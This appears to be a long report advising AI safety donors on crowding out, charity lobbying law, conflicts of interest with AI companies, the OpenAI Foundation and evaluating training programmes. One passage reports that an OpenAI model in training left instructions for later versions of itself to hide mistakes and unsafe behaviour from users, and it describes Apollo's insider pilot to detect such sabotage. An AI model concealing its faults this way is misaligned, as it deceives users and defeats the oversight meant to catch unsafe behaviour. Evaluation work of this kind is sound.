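The rules for AI Forge, as described in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, leave many gaps for donors to fill. Only US universities and military academies can lead a project, and each can submit one idea per cycle. A nonprofit laboratory could at most join as a university's partner, and a research group in Toronto can't apply. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident, and foreign nationals in other roles need approval before the selected teams present their plans. Projects last 12 months.

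DARPA (2026) wants AI Forge to take on the early risk so that AI companies will then invest in the same research. Donors who fund this kind of work should follow the results, because they may be able to stop paying for a line of research once companies or the government take it over. DARPA expects to issue new calls about every six months, and it encourages open-source licences, so outsiders should be able to build on what the programme produces.

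### Does private money replace public money?

Suppose a government plans to spend $10 million on testing AI models. A donor gives the testers $4 million, and the government then cuts its planned spending to $6 million. The testers have gained nothing, and the donor has in effect given $4 million to the national budget. Economists call this crowding out. A donation can also increase government spending. If the donor's $4 million shows that the work is worthwhile, the government might spend $15 million.

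Most research looks at the effect of public money on private giving. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) followed more than 8,000 US charities and found that a government grant reduced other income by about 75 cents per dollar, almost entirely because the charities did less fundraising. De Wit and Bekkers (2017) combined many such studies in *Government Support and Charitable Donations*. They found that an extra dollar of public money reduced giving by an average of 64 cents in experiments but increased it by 6 cents in studies of real donations.

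The evidence from science is more encouraging. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, found that a 1 per cent rise in federal funding for a university field was associated with a 0.41 per cent rise in its funding from nonprofits. They tried to account for promising fields attracting money from all funders at once, but that effect is hard to remove completely.

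An AI safety donor usually needs to know how governments respond to private gifts. In *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, Heutel (2014) used US charities' tax returns to test both this and how private donors respond to government grants. He found strong evidence that government grants attracted donations. His estimates also suggested that donations displaced some government grants, but that result was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

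None of these studies looked at AI safety, where a handful of donors may provide more than some governments do, so it would be wrong to apply their figures to a gift to AISI.

The Alignment Project's total funding grew by £12 million after new partners joined, so the British government's first contribution probably helped to attract private money. Nobody knows whether the government would have added more if OpenAI and the others had not joined.

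Private money can also displace public work by hiring the people who do it, as Resolution did at AISI. Public money can have the same effect on nonprofits. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that much of the US government's research spending went into higher pay, because the number of scientists grows slowly. Goolsbee calculated that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30 to 50 per cent too high. AI safety researchers are also scarce, so training more of them lets donors and governments get more research for the same money.

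Before giving to a public programme, a donor can ask the officials in charge for next year's budget with and without the gift. It is better still if the government commits its own money in writing before the donor does. The safest choice is to pay for something the government has already refused to fund or isn't allowed to fund.

### What US charities may do about laws and elections

US tax law treats lobbying and election campaigns differently. Lobbying means trying to influence legislation, including ballot measures. Commenting on a regulator's draft rule usually doesn't count as lobbying, and neither does publishing a balanced study that reaches a firm conclusion about a bill, as long as it doesn't urge readers to contact their representatives.

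Public charities may do some lobbying. Most can choose a limit set by a formula: 20 per cent of the first $500,000 they spend on their mission each year, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million. A policy group that spends $4 million a year could therefore spend $350,000 on lobbying, of which no more than a quarter, $87,500, could go on urging the public to contact lawmakers. A charity reaches the $1 million cap when it spends $17 million a year.

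Private foundations effectively can't lobby, because they owe a penalty tax on any money they spend on it. They can still give general support to a public charity that lobbies, provided they don't earmark the money for lobbying. They can also fund a specific project that includes lobbying, up to the amount of its non-lobbying budget. If a $500,000 project includes $60,000 of lobbying, the foundation can normally give up to $440,000. Some funders are stricter than the law requires. The multi-agent call, for example, bars lobbying in every project it funds.

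Neither kind of charity may support or oppose a candidate for public office. Donors who want to do so, or who want to pay for unlimited lobbying, have to use other vehicles:

- A social welfare organisation, known as a 501(c)(4) after its section of the tax code, can lobby without limit for its cause and take some part in elections, as long as elections aren't its main activity.
- A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It has to disclose its donors.
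- A limited liability company that belongs to the donor can make grants, invest and pay for politics, and it has no payout requirement.

Donors get no charitable deduction for political spending through any of these. At the top federal tax rate, a deduction is worth up to about 35 cents per dollar in 2026, so a $1 million gift to a charity can cost the donor as little as $650,000. The same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $1 million, so it has to do about one and a half times as much good to be the better choice.

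Money in a donor-advised fund or a private foundation can never go to a candidate's campaign or a super PAC. Anyone with new wealth from Anthropic who might want to support candidates should therefore decide how much to keep out of them before making an irrevocable gift.

### Donor-funded staff in government offices

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Coefficient Giving was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some of the fellows worked for the people writing AI policy.

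Critics objected that one billionaire's foundation was helping to decide who advised Congress. They thought the fellows would draw attention away from existing harms, such as discrimination by AI systems, and towards distant catastrophes. They also feared that the funder's network favoured licences for advanced AI, which could protect leading companies from competition. Moskovitz had invested in one of those companies, Anthropic.

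Horizon replied that its funders had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows worked. Its supporters could add that the offices choose whom to accept, that Congress has few staff who understand AI, and that outside organisations have paid for science fellows there since the 1970s. Without such fellows, lawmakers might depend even more on company lobbyists.

That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Horizon later placed new groups of fellows, and Congress passed no licensing law in the two years after the first article. The reporting established who paid and where the fellows worked, but it didn't show that a fellow had changed a bill. The absence of a licensing law doesn't show that the fellows had no influence, since an adviser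 can also affect which witnesses a committee hears or which questions it asks.

The critics were right about the conflict of interest, which would exist even if every fellow behaved perfectly. A donor to such a programme should require it to publish each fellow's name, host office and source of salary, and should stay out of selection and placement. Having several funders with different politics would make the programme harder to dismiss. Congress could solve the problem more directly by hiring its own technical staff, but donors can't do that for it.

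### Talks between countries

Donors also pay for unofficial meetings between experts from rival countries. The participants can discuss ideas that their governments aren't ready to propose, and a government can ignore a meeting that goes badly. The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 when the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Its admirers credit it with helping to make possible the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, though governments negotiated the treaty and might have reached it anyway.

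The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several things no AI system should do, including copying or improving itself without human approval. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two one-year grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Together they are less than 0.3 per cent of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. Astralis also funds international cooperation in Asia, including China.

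Meetings like these are cheap enough that even a small chance of helping governments agree could justify the cost. But scientists can sign a statement without having any power to carry it out, and a donor will find it hard to tell whether officials paid attention. The donor should ask which officials will hear about the discussion, and whether the scientists are working on a problem that negotiators would face, such as how one country could check another's AI training without seeing its secrets. The organisers also need legal advice on export controls before anyone shares technical details.

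## Working with AI companies while keeping grantees independent

AI companies have things that donors can't buy, including unreleased models, detailed records of how those models behaved in training, and the engineers who built them. They also have far more computing power than any nonprofit. Safety researchers often need some of this. But a group that evaluates a company's safety may come to rely on that company's help and then hesitate to publish a finding that could end it.

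### What only a company can provide

During training, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. An outsider who tested only the finished model could easily have missed this. Six researchers from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, will now look for similar problems from inside OpenAI in a pilot project, according to UA.News' *OpenAI залучить шістьох дослідників Apollo для оцінювання безпеки ШІ*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI will give them relevant code and data, results from training runs, and access to unfinished versions of its models.

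The terms leave OpenAI with a lot of control:

- The access covers only agreed questions, particular models and set periods.
- OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.
- OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything just because it looks bad.
- Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence that Apollo publishes to support them.

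The limit on evidence matters most to outsiders, who have to trust Apollo if it reports that it found no sabotage but can't show why. The pilot lasts four months and will produce two reports, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. Apollo will therefore be writing its findings around the time it might hope for an extension. OpenAI also has agreements with three other evaluators (METR, Transluce and Goodfire), so it could replace one it found difficult.

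Donors can't supply this kind of access, but they can give a group enough money to survive losing it. Suppose a testing group receives $3 million in grants and $2 million in computing credits from an AI company. The group can truthfully say it takes no money from AI companies, yet 40 per cent of its resources come from one. A donor should ask for a list of such gifts alongside the accounts. The donor could also promise to pay for several months of computing if the company withdrew the credits after a critical report.

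A grant agreement can also require the group to disclose in each report what the company withheld, whether it saw a draft and what it asked to change. These terms take little effort to meet, and the group can point to them when it negotiates with the company.

### Company money for safety research

The leading companies' joint grant programme, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, has been small. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch AI is more than six times the fund's original minimum of $10 million. Manifund reports that the fund, which is apparently winding down, last announced grantees in December 2025 and plans to spend its remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

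While the Meridian Institute ran the fund, there was some separation between the companies and the researchers they paid. That separation ended when the companies' own industry body took over. A similar fund in future would be more independent if the companies provided several years of funding at the start and had no say in who ran it afterwards.

Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. The fund will pay for researchers' time, computing costs, conference travel and the time of experts on Mercor's own platform. Applicants must be in the United States or Britain. The money goes to their institution, which can be a university, a nonprofit or a small company, as long as it doesn't sell AI training data.

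Mercor's customers include the developers whose models these researchers may criticise. This conflict of interest is weaker than if a developer funded them directly, because Mercor doesn't need any particular model to pass a test. The fund would suit a project with a definite end, such as comparing methods for detecting whether a model distinguishes tests from real use. It is less suitable as the main income of a group that needs to still exist in five years.

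Nvidia's October 2026 promise of computing power for British research on AI agents has a much larger stated value, at $250 million over five years. Nvidia's gross margins have been above 70 per cent in recent years. If that margin applies here, the computing would cost Nvidia less than $75 million to provide.

The value to researchers could also be well below $250 million. A laboratory that would have spent $200,000 on computing, and now receives $1 million worth, saves $200,000 in cash. The other $800,000 of computing is worth only as much as the extra experiments it allows. The laboratory can't use it to pay salaries, so a donor who hires people to use the computing may achieve more than one who buys additional chips. Nvidia has no obvious reason to favour one AI developer over another, but it profits when they buy more chips. Researchers who study whether governments should restrict chip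 sales would therefore be wise to pay for their own computing.

OpenAI, the company, also funds outside work directly. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion to help protect essential services from cyberattacks, starting in the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes the help as AI tools, training and technical support, so a large part of it may not be cash. This commitment is separate from the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion pledge.

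A month earlier, OpenAI had awarded grants to 14 policy projects led by independent organisations. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) explains that the grants help others to test, challenge and build on proposals the company published in April. Even if every grantee is free to disagree, OpenAI has chosen which proposals they start from. A think tank that spends a year assessing those proposals has less time to develop ones that OpenAI would never suggest. Other donors can correct for this by funding work on policies that no company wants to discuss.

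### The OpenAI Foundation's money

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, received a 26 per cent stake in the business when OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025. The stake was then worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* gives $130 billion as the company's value, which seems to be a mistake.

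The OpenAI Foundation's predecessor granted only $7.6 million in 2024, Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. The sums are now far larger, but the amounts announced, committed in signed agreements and paid differ widely.

| Stage | Amount | Date | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term commitment | $25 billion | October 2025 | Health and AI resilience, with no deadline |
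| One-year goal | At least $1 billion | March 2026 | All programmes |
| Specific commitments announced | $815 million | September 2026 | All programmes |
| Grant agreements approved | More than $750 million | September 2026 | All programmes |
| Grants paid | Nearly $200 million | September 2026 | All programmes |
| Grants close to final | More than $130 million | June 2026 | AI resilience only |

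Manifund cites Inside Philanthropy for the September figures. The one-year goal counts signed agreements, so the Foundation could meet it while much of the money was still unpaid. This is normal for multi-year grants, but a charity waiting for money needs to know whether a figure means money committed or money paid.

Despite its name, the Foundation is legally a public charity, so it has no minimum payout. A private foundation with $130 billion would have to distribute 5 per cent, or about $6.5 billion, a year. The Foundation's goal of $1 billion is less than 1 per cent of its October 2025 assets. In its defence, most of those assets are shares in a company that isn't publicly traded, and the Foundation built its grantmaking staff almost from nothing in 2026. Spending $6.5 billion in its first year would probably have led to a lot of bad grants.

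The money for AI resilience isn't all for AI safety either. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, lists four initial areas in *Resilience in the age of AI*: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, keeping AI models under human control, and understanding how AI affects young people. The Foundation hasn't published each area's share, but if $130 million were split equally, the work on controlling models would get about $33 million.

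The Foundation also had not published its list of AI resilience grants by 1 November 2026, so other donors can't tell which laboratories already have this money. As a public charity, it must name most of its US grantees in its tax return, but the return for 2026 may not be due until November 2027. Until then, donors have to ask each applicant whether it has Foundation money.

The Foundation has been much more open about its community grants. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that nearly 3,000 organisations applied to the fund's first open call and that 208 shared $40.5 million. The Foundation then gave $9.5 million to groups working mainly on health and journalism, and another $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October 2026. These grants aren't for AI safety, but they show that the Foundation can publish a long list of recipients quickly.

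### Who controls the OpenAI Foundation

In January 2026 the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI shared all but one director, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The attorneys general of California and Delaware had approved OpenAI's restructuring three months earlier, with conditions on oversight, and had acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest.

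More than 60 organisations have joined Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that wants the charity's assets to serve the public. One of its leaders, Orson Aguilar, asks whether the Foundation is more than "a drawer on Sam Altman's desk" (Altman is OpenAI's chief executive). Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation compares the restructuring with the conversion of nonprofit health insurers in California in the 1990s. Those deals put the charitable assets into new foundations whose boards were separate from the companies. The coalition also wants the Foundation to hold assets other than OpenAI shares, in case the shares collapse in value.

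OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, sees the close connection as an advantage because the Foundation's stake grows if the company succeeds, so the Foundation can give more away. Supporters can also point to the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls a large drug company and funds much medical research. Critics reply that the Danish foundation has an independent board and makes large, predictable grants every year.

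Taylor's argument works better for medical research than for AI safety. A cure is just as useful if OpenAI's shares paid for it. But Zaremba also wants independent institutions that evaluate the safety of AI models. If the Foundation funds an institution that then finds a serious fault in OpenAI's next model, the finding could lower the value of the Foundation's assets. Many of the same directors would be responsible for both the model's release and the grant.

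There is mixed evidence on how OpenAI treats its critics. During its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI looked for links between him and several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, by subpoenaing their internal messages about organising and funding. A company may have a legitimate reason to ask for evidence in a lawsuit, but small nonprofits saw the demands as intimidation. But the OpenAI Foundation also gave $450,000 in general support to PICO California, a community organising network in the coalition of critics. PICO's director said the grant added no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities, and that PICO would keep campaigning.

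One such grant is encouraging, but it is a small test because PICO doesn't need OpenAI's models to do its work and its criticism is unlikely to delay a product. The harder case would be a testing group that received several million dollars a year and then advised against a profitable release.

The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that Paul Christiano had joined its board. He is an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI and later led AI safety work for the US government. His knowledge should help the board recognise good safety research, but one new director can't make the Foundation independent of the company.

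If the Foundation wants credible evaluators, it could irrevocably give an outside funder several years of money and let that funder choose and renew the grants. A group that receives money directly from the Foundation should ask for most of it early and find another funder for any work on OpenAI's own models.

### The dispute over gifts from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged shares worth well over $100 billion to charity. Much of the public debate about how this could affect AI safety groups appears in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 article in Transformer, an AI news publication. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has also received money from Longview and from Jeff Kaufman, who appears in the article. Transformer disclosed all of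 this, but it was still reporting on its own funders and on donors those funders hope to advise.

Critics expect the money to favour work that Anthropic finds useful, such as alignment research and tests that feed into its safety policy. They expect much less to go to PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which both want to halt the development of more powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's US branch, has already accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests, but Coefficient Giving may have thought the group's work was weak.

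Recipients could also lose public trust. A commenter quoted in Transformer warned that opponents could portray groups with such donors as part of a lobbying operation for Anthropic's shareholders. The accusation could hurt a policy group even if its donors never asked for anything.

Other people see the donors' jobs as an advantage. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, would be very enthusiastic if Anthropic's staff used their money to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than almost anyone. He also warns that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. An engineer at Anthropic may be an excellent judge of which alignment projects will work but still be a poor choice to fund the group that audits Anthropic.

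Defenders can add that employees give as individuals and disagree with one another, which is partly true. But under Anthropic's matching programme, a $1 million gift from a long-serving employee can come with $3 million from the company. A grantee that accepts gifts from staff but refuses company money has to decide whether to accept the matching money.

Self-interest is also hard to separate from belief. People who think all work on advanced AI should stop are unlikely to take a job at Anthropic, so even completely selfless employees would probably give little to PauseAI. The critics could therefore be right about where the money will go even if self-interest isn't the reason.

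Jaan Tallinn shows that an investor in an AI company can support groups whose success would cost him money. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, but his published priorities for SFF include speed limits and off-switches for AI, and he continues to fund MIRI. One person can't show what thousands of employees will do, and Tallinn's views on AI risk are older than Anthropic.

Whatever the motive, a donor with no AI shares will probably replace less money that others would have given by funding a group that wants to slow or stop AI development than by funding a well-known alignment laboratory.

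### Anthropic's political spending

Anthropic's own political activity makes the problem of public trust worse. By March 2026 it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety regulation, including Valerie Foushee, a member of Congress, and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator. Transformer counted another $401,250 in donations from Anthropic's employees to campaigns for Bores, Foushee and two other state politicians.

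These gifts show that some staff are willing to donate in support of regulation that would bind their employer. The gifts are weak evidence of independence from Anthropic, because the company supported some of the same candidates. A better test would be whether employees support a candidate or bill that Anthropic opposes.

A policy group might receive $2 million from Anthropic's employees and then publish a study in favour of a bill that Anthropic wants. The study may be excellent and the group may have believed in the bill for years, but an opponent can easily connect the study to the money. The group should disclose the gift before it publishes the study. Declining the money may be better if other donors can cover its budget.

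Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund raises a similar question about control. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a company and not a charity so that it can move between different kinds of giving. But unlike a charity, such a company doesn't have to publish a tax return listing its grants. Anthropic said in October that it would describe the fund's governance in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. An evaluator should wait for those details before asking the fund for money. The ban on using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving doesn't stop the company from using its other money for both.

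### Whose money grantees refuse

Anthropic's safety policy already requires that the outside bodies reviewing it have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the current version, has acknowledged that this is difficult. Many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to review the company. Karnofsky himself is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

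Organisations have set different limits on their ties to AI companies. Transformer reported the rules for METR, Epoch AI and Tarbell in March 2026, and the other two come from Manifund.

| Organisation | Rule | Conflict removed | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions | Payment by the people whose decisions it reviews | It needs the companies' models and data |
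| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies | None | A company can pay for a test that its own models will take |
| Tarbell | No money from leading AI companies or, at present, their staff | Journalists covering their donors' employer | Journalists covering other funders, such as Coefficient Giving |
| Astralis | No money from major AI companies, their staff, governments or parties active in AI policy | Pressure from companies and officials whom its grantees try to influence | Donors may own AI shares without working for an AI company |
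| Coefficient Giving | By default, keeps no shares in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in | Profit from the policies it funds | It still wants the companies it chose to succeed |

Read literally, METR's donation rule would allow a gift from an Anthropic engineer who never deals with METR, but METR says it is much stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The rule covers only money, but METR has also used free computing credits from AI companies, and a company can still refuse it access to the next model.

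Epoch AI's experience shows why disclosure matters when a group takes company money. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch didn't make this public until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about OpenAI's role, and Epoch later said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. None of this proves the score was false, but it gave readers good reason to doubt it. A group that sells work to AI companies should refuse any contract that keeps the customer's name secret.

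In March 2026, several well-known organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI, had no published rule on gifts from AI companies' staff. They may decide case by case. A rule written in advance makes a large gift easier to refuse, because the board doesn't have to tell a particular donor that it distrusts them.

Indirect gifts can get around any of these rules. An Anthropic employee can give anonymously through a donor-advised fund, or through a pooled fund, where the gift mixes with other donors' money. A strict group would have to ask each intermediary where its money came from and reserve the right to return it. Tarbell or METR could reasonably accept money from a large pool if only a small share came from such employees, since the employees couldn't direct or withdraw it. The case for accepting is weaker if one company's staff supply 80 per cent of the fund.

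A group that turns down money from AI companies and their staff has to rely more on its remaining donors, which in AI safety usually means Coefficient Giving. That makes a gift from someone with no connection to the industry especially useful to groups such as METR. A group that needs money from AI employees can still limit how much of its funding comes from them, take several years' funding upfront, and sell donated stock as soon as it is allowed to. After selling, the group no longer has a financial interest in the stock's price, but it may still hope for another gift.

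### Giving the shares to a malaria charity

Coefficient Giving makes grants and also invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. If it kept the shares, it could profit from the policies that its grantees recommend. Suppose it owned part of a company that audits AI models and also funded a think tank that campaigned for compulsory audits. If the campaign succeeded, the shares would rise in value.

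On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures would keep a stake in such companies. They will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. According to Manifund, the charity says Coefficient Giving expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The shares' eventual value is uncertain.

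This is a stronger safeguard than disclosure because it removes most of the funder's financial interest. The Against Malaria Foundation is also a sensible choice of charity, since it has no role in AI policy and therefore little opportunity to help the companies whose shares it owns.

Some of the benefit may still return to causes that Coefficient Giving supports. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of GiveWell, which has long recommended the Against Malaria Foundation. If the charity's shares gain $100 million in value, GiveWell can send it less and spend more elsewhere. More of Coefficient Giving's global health goals would then be met without it paying for them. This gives Coefficient Giving some incentive, though a much weaker one than personal profit.

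The arrangement also doesn't remove reputational conflicts of interest. Staff who chose to invest in a company will want it to do well, and may be slow to fund research showing that its product doesn't work. Someone who had no part in the investment should therefore decide on grants that could help or harm the company. The rule covers only what Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures own. Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, so a grantee working on Anthropic should ask what has happened to that stake.

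### What $30 million bought at OpenAI

Funders sometimes accept a close relationship with an AI company because they hope to influence it. Open Philanthropy tried this in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit research laboratory. It promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected to benefit mainly from the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and less from the effect of the money itself.

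The grant was large enough to matter at first. According to Beaty, OpenAI's nonprofit had expenses of $51 million in 2018, so $10 million a year would have covered about a fifth of them. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. After that, OpenAI could easily have replaced Open Philanthropy's money.

The grant involved unusually strong conflicts of interest. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Open Philanthropy published these facts with the grant. This let readers discount its judgement, but disclosure was no substitute for an assessment by someone without those ties.

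Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year, though not as the funder's representative. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. After almost all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, he returned within five days and Toner lost her seat.

Defenders of the grant can argue that a safety-minded director was better than none, and that Karnofsky may have prevented mistakes that outsiders never heard about. Critics answer that the money and the association made OpenAI more respectable to researchers who cared about safety, which helped it recruit people who then made its models more powerful. The public record doesn't show which side is right, because board discussions are private and nobody knows whom OpenAI would have appointed instead.

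The events of 2023 show how little power a board seat can give in a crisis. The directors could legally dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't run the company without its staff and its main investor. Open Philanthropy's financial influence had ended even earlier, once OpenAI found a partner that could provide more than thirty times as much money.

A donor who wanted the same influence today would have to pay much more. Thirty million dollars is about 0.006 per cent of OpenAI's valuation in October 2025. The same sum could pay six researchers like those in Apollo's pilot for more than a decade, at $400,000 each a year. They would have no vote on the board, but they could tell the public what they found if their contract protected the right to publish.

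## Checking results and answering to the public

A funder may never learn whether a grant made a catastrophe less likely, but it still has to decide whether to renew it. The public also has a reason to ask what these grants achieve, because tax deductions pay for part of them and some of the money influences policy.

### Why results are hard to measure

AI safety grants are meant to prevent AI disasters. If none happens in the next twenty years, the grants may have worked, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared. A research programme that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent would be enormously valuable, but nobody could observe the difference.

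Effects also come late. Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS says the programme's most important results, such as new research organisations, typically appear 6 to 18 months after a fellow finishes. Funders often have to decide before then whether to renew a grant.

Several funders can also claim the same success. If three of them each give $1 million towards a $3 million test that couldn't go ahead with less, and a government adopts it, each can truthfully say the test would not exist without its grant. But if each reports a full success for $1 million, the test appears to have cost $1 million instead of $3 million. Training programmes have the same problem. Someone who takes a BlueDot course, then joins AI Safety Camp and then MATS can appear in all three programmes' success figures.

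### Outputs, outcomes and reduced risk

Outputs are what a grantee produces, such as papers and graduates. Outcomes are changes in what other people do, such as a regulator adopting a test or a parliament changing a law. A donor can count outputs and check many outcomes, but can only estimate how much either reduced the risk from AI.

MATS reports that its fellows' output includes more than 150 co-written papers, which other papers have cited over 7,400 times. It also measured an outcome in a follow-up to its spring 2024 extension programme, finding that 61 per cent of participants were working full-time on AI safety within five months. These figures do not show that AI systems became safer.

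A successful paper can even make things worse. Safety researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, has helped. It made models better at following instructions but also easier to sell, so one honest evaluator could count the research as a success and another could count it as a harm.

The amount a funder gives away is neither an output nor an outcome. Coefficient Giving says its real goal isn't to move money, and it treats its rapid growth only as a proxy for finding good opportunities.

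### The cost of one additional researcher

Suppose a training programme costs $50,000 a fellow. Afterwards 80 per cent of fellows enter the field, but half of those would have entered anyway. Out of 100 fellows, who cost $5 million in total, the programme adds 40 researchers to the field, so each additional researcher costs $125,000:

cost per additional researcher = cost per fellow ÷ (share who enter × share of those who would not have entered otherwise)

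Dividing the $50,000 cost by the 80 per cent who enter would give $62,500, half the true figure. The $50,000 is illustrative but plausible. A MATS fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager.

Without the programme, the employer might also have hired someone just as good. If so, the programme has helped its graduate but has not added to the field's work. The table shows how the cost changes with both guesses.

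| Share of entrants who would have entered anyway | Cost if nobody else could have filled the jobs | Cost if someone equally good would have filled half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $83,000 | $167,000 |
| 50% | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| 75% | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| 90% | $625,000 | $1,250,000 |

The placement rate is 80 per cent in every row, but the highest cost is 15 times the lowest, so a donor who knows only the placement rate knows very little about the programme's value.

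Kidd objects that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety sooner, and that most of them need not be people who would otherwise never have joined. Getting people in sooner does help, but the benefit is easy to overstate. If the programme's 40 additional researchers each work for five years, they add 200 years of research. If the other 40, who would have joined anyway, start six months early, they add 20 more. If the research will be useful for only two more years, the totals are 80 years and 20. Speed therefore matters most to donors who expect transformative AI very soon.

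### MATS's 80 per cent

MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, has repeated the figure to other donors. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in his 2025 letter that over 80 per cent of alumni work full-time in the field, and disclosed that his wife had joined MATS's staff.

The figure doesn't show how many of these people would have entered the field anyway, whether they took jobs that others could have done, or how good their work is. It also depends on who is counted as working in the field. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78 per cent of respondents were doing alignment work, but only 49 per cent had a job or internship in the field. The other 29 per cent were doing research independently.

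That survey was answered by 72 people, or 46 per cent of the alumni MATS asked. The true share doing alignment work could have been anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the others were, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. MATS said it was also researching where each graduate worked, since this is usually public. The later figure of 80 per cent may rest on that better method.

The survey asked what difference MATS had made, and 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. The combined figure does not show how many chose "possibly", which is a weak claim. Thirty per cent of alumni would have attended without a stipend. They might well have been motivated enough to find another way into the field, though they could also just have had savings.

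### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one published its full cost per outcome. BlueDot, for example, says that 25 per cent of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term or explain its method.

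Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly won a place on a programme with people who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have been about equally promising when they applied, so a later difference is probably due to the programme. An evaluator could check 18 months later who works full-time on AI safety, mostly from public profiles and without a survey. The programmes already have the application scores, although they may need applicants' consent to use them for research.

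MATS should have enough applicants for a study comparing fellows with rejected finalists. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, about 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers, which leaves about 480 rejected finalists. The comparison would be imperfect, because mentors chose the fellows and may have seen qualities that the scores missed.

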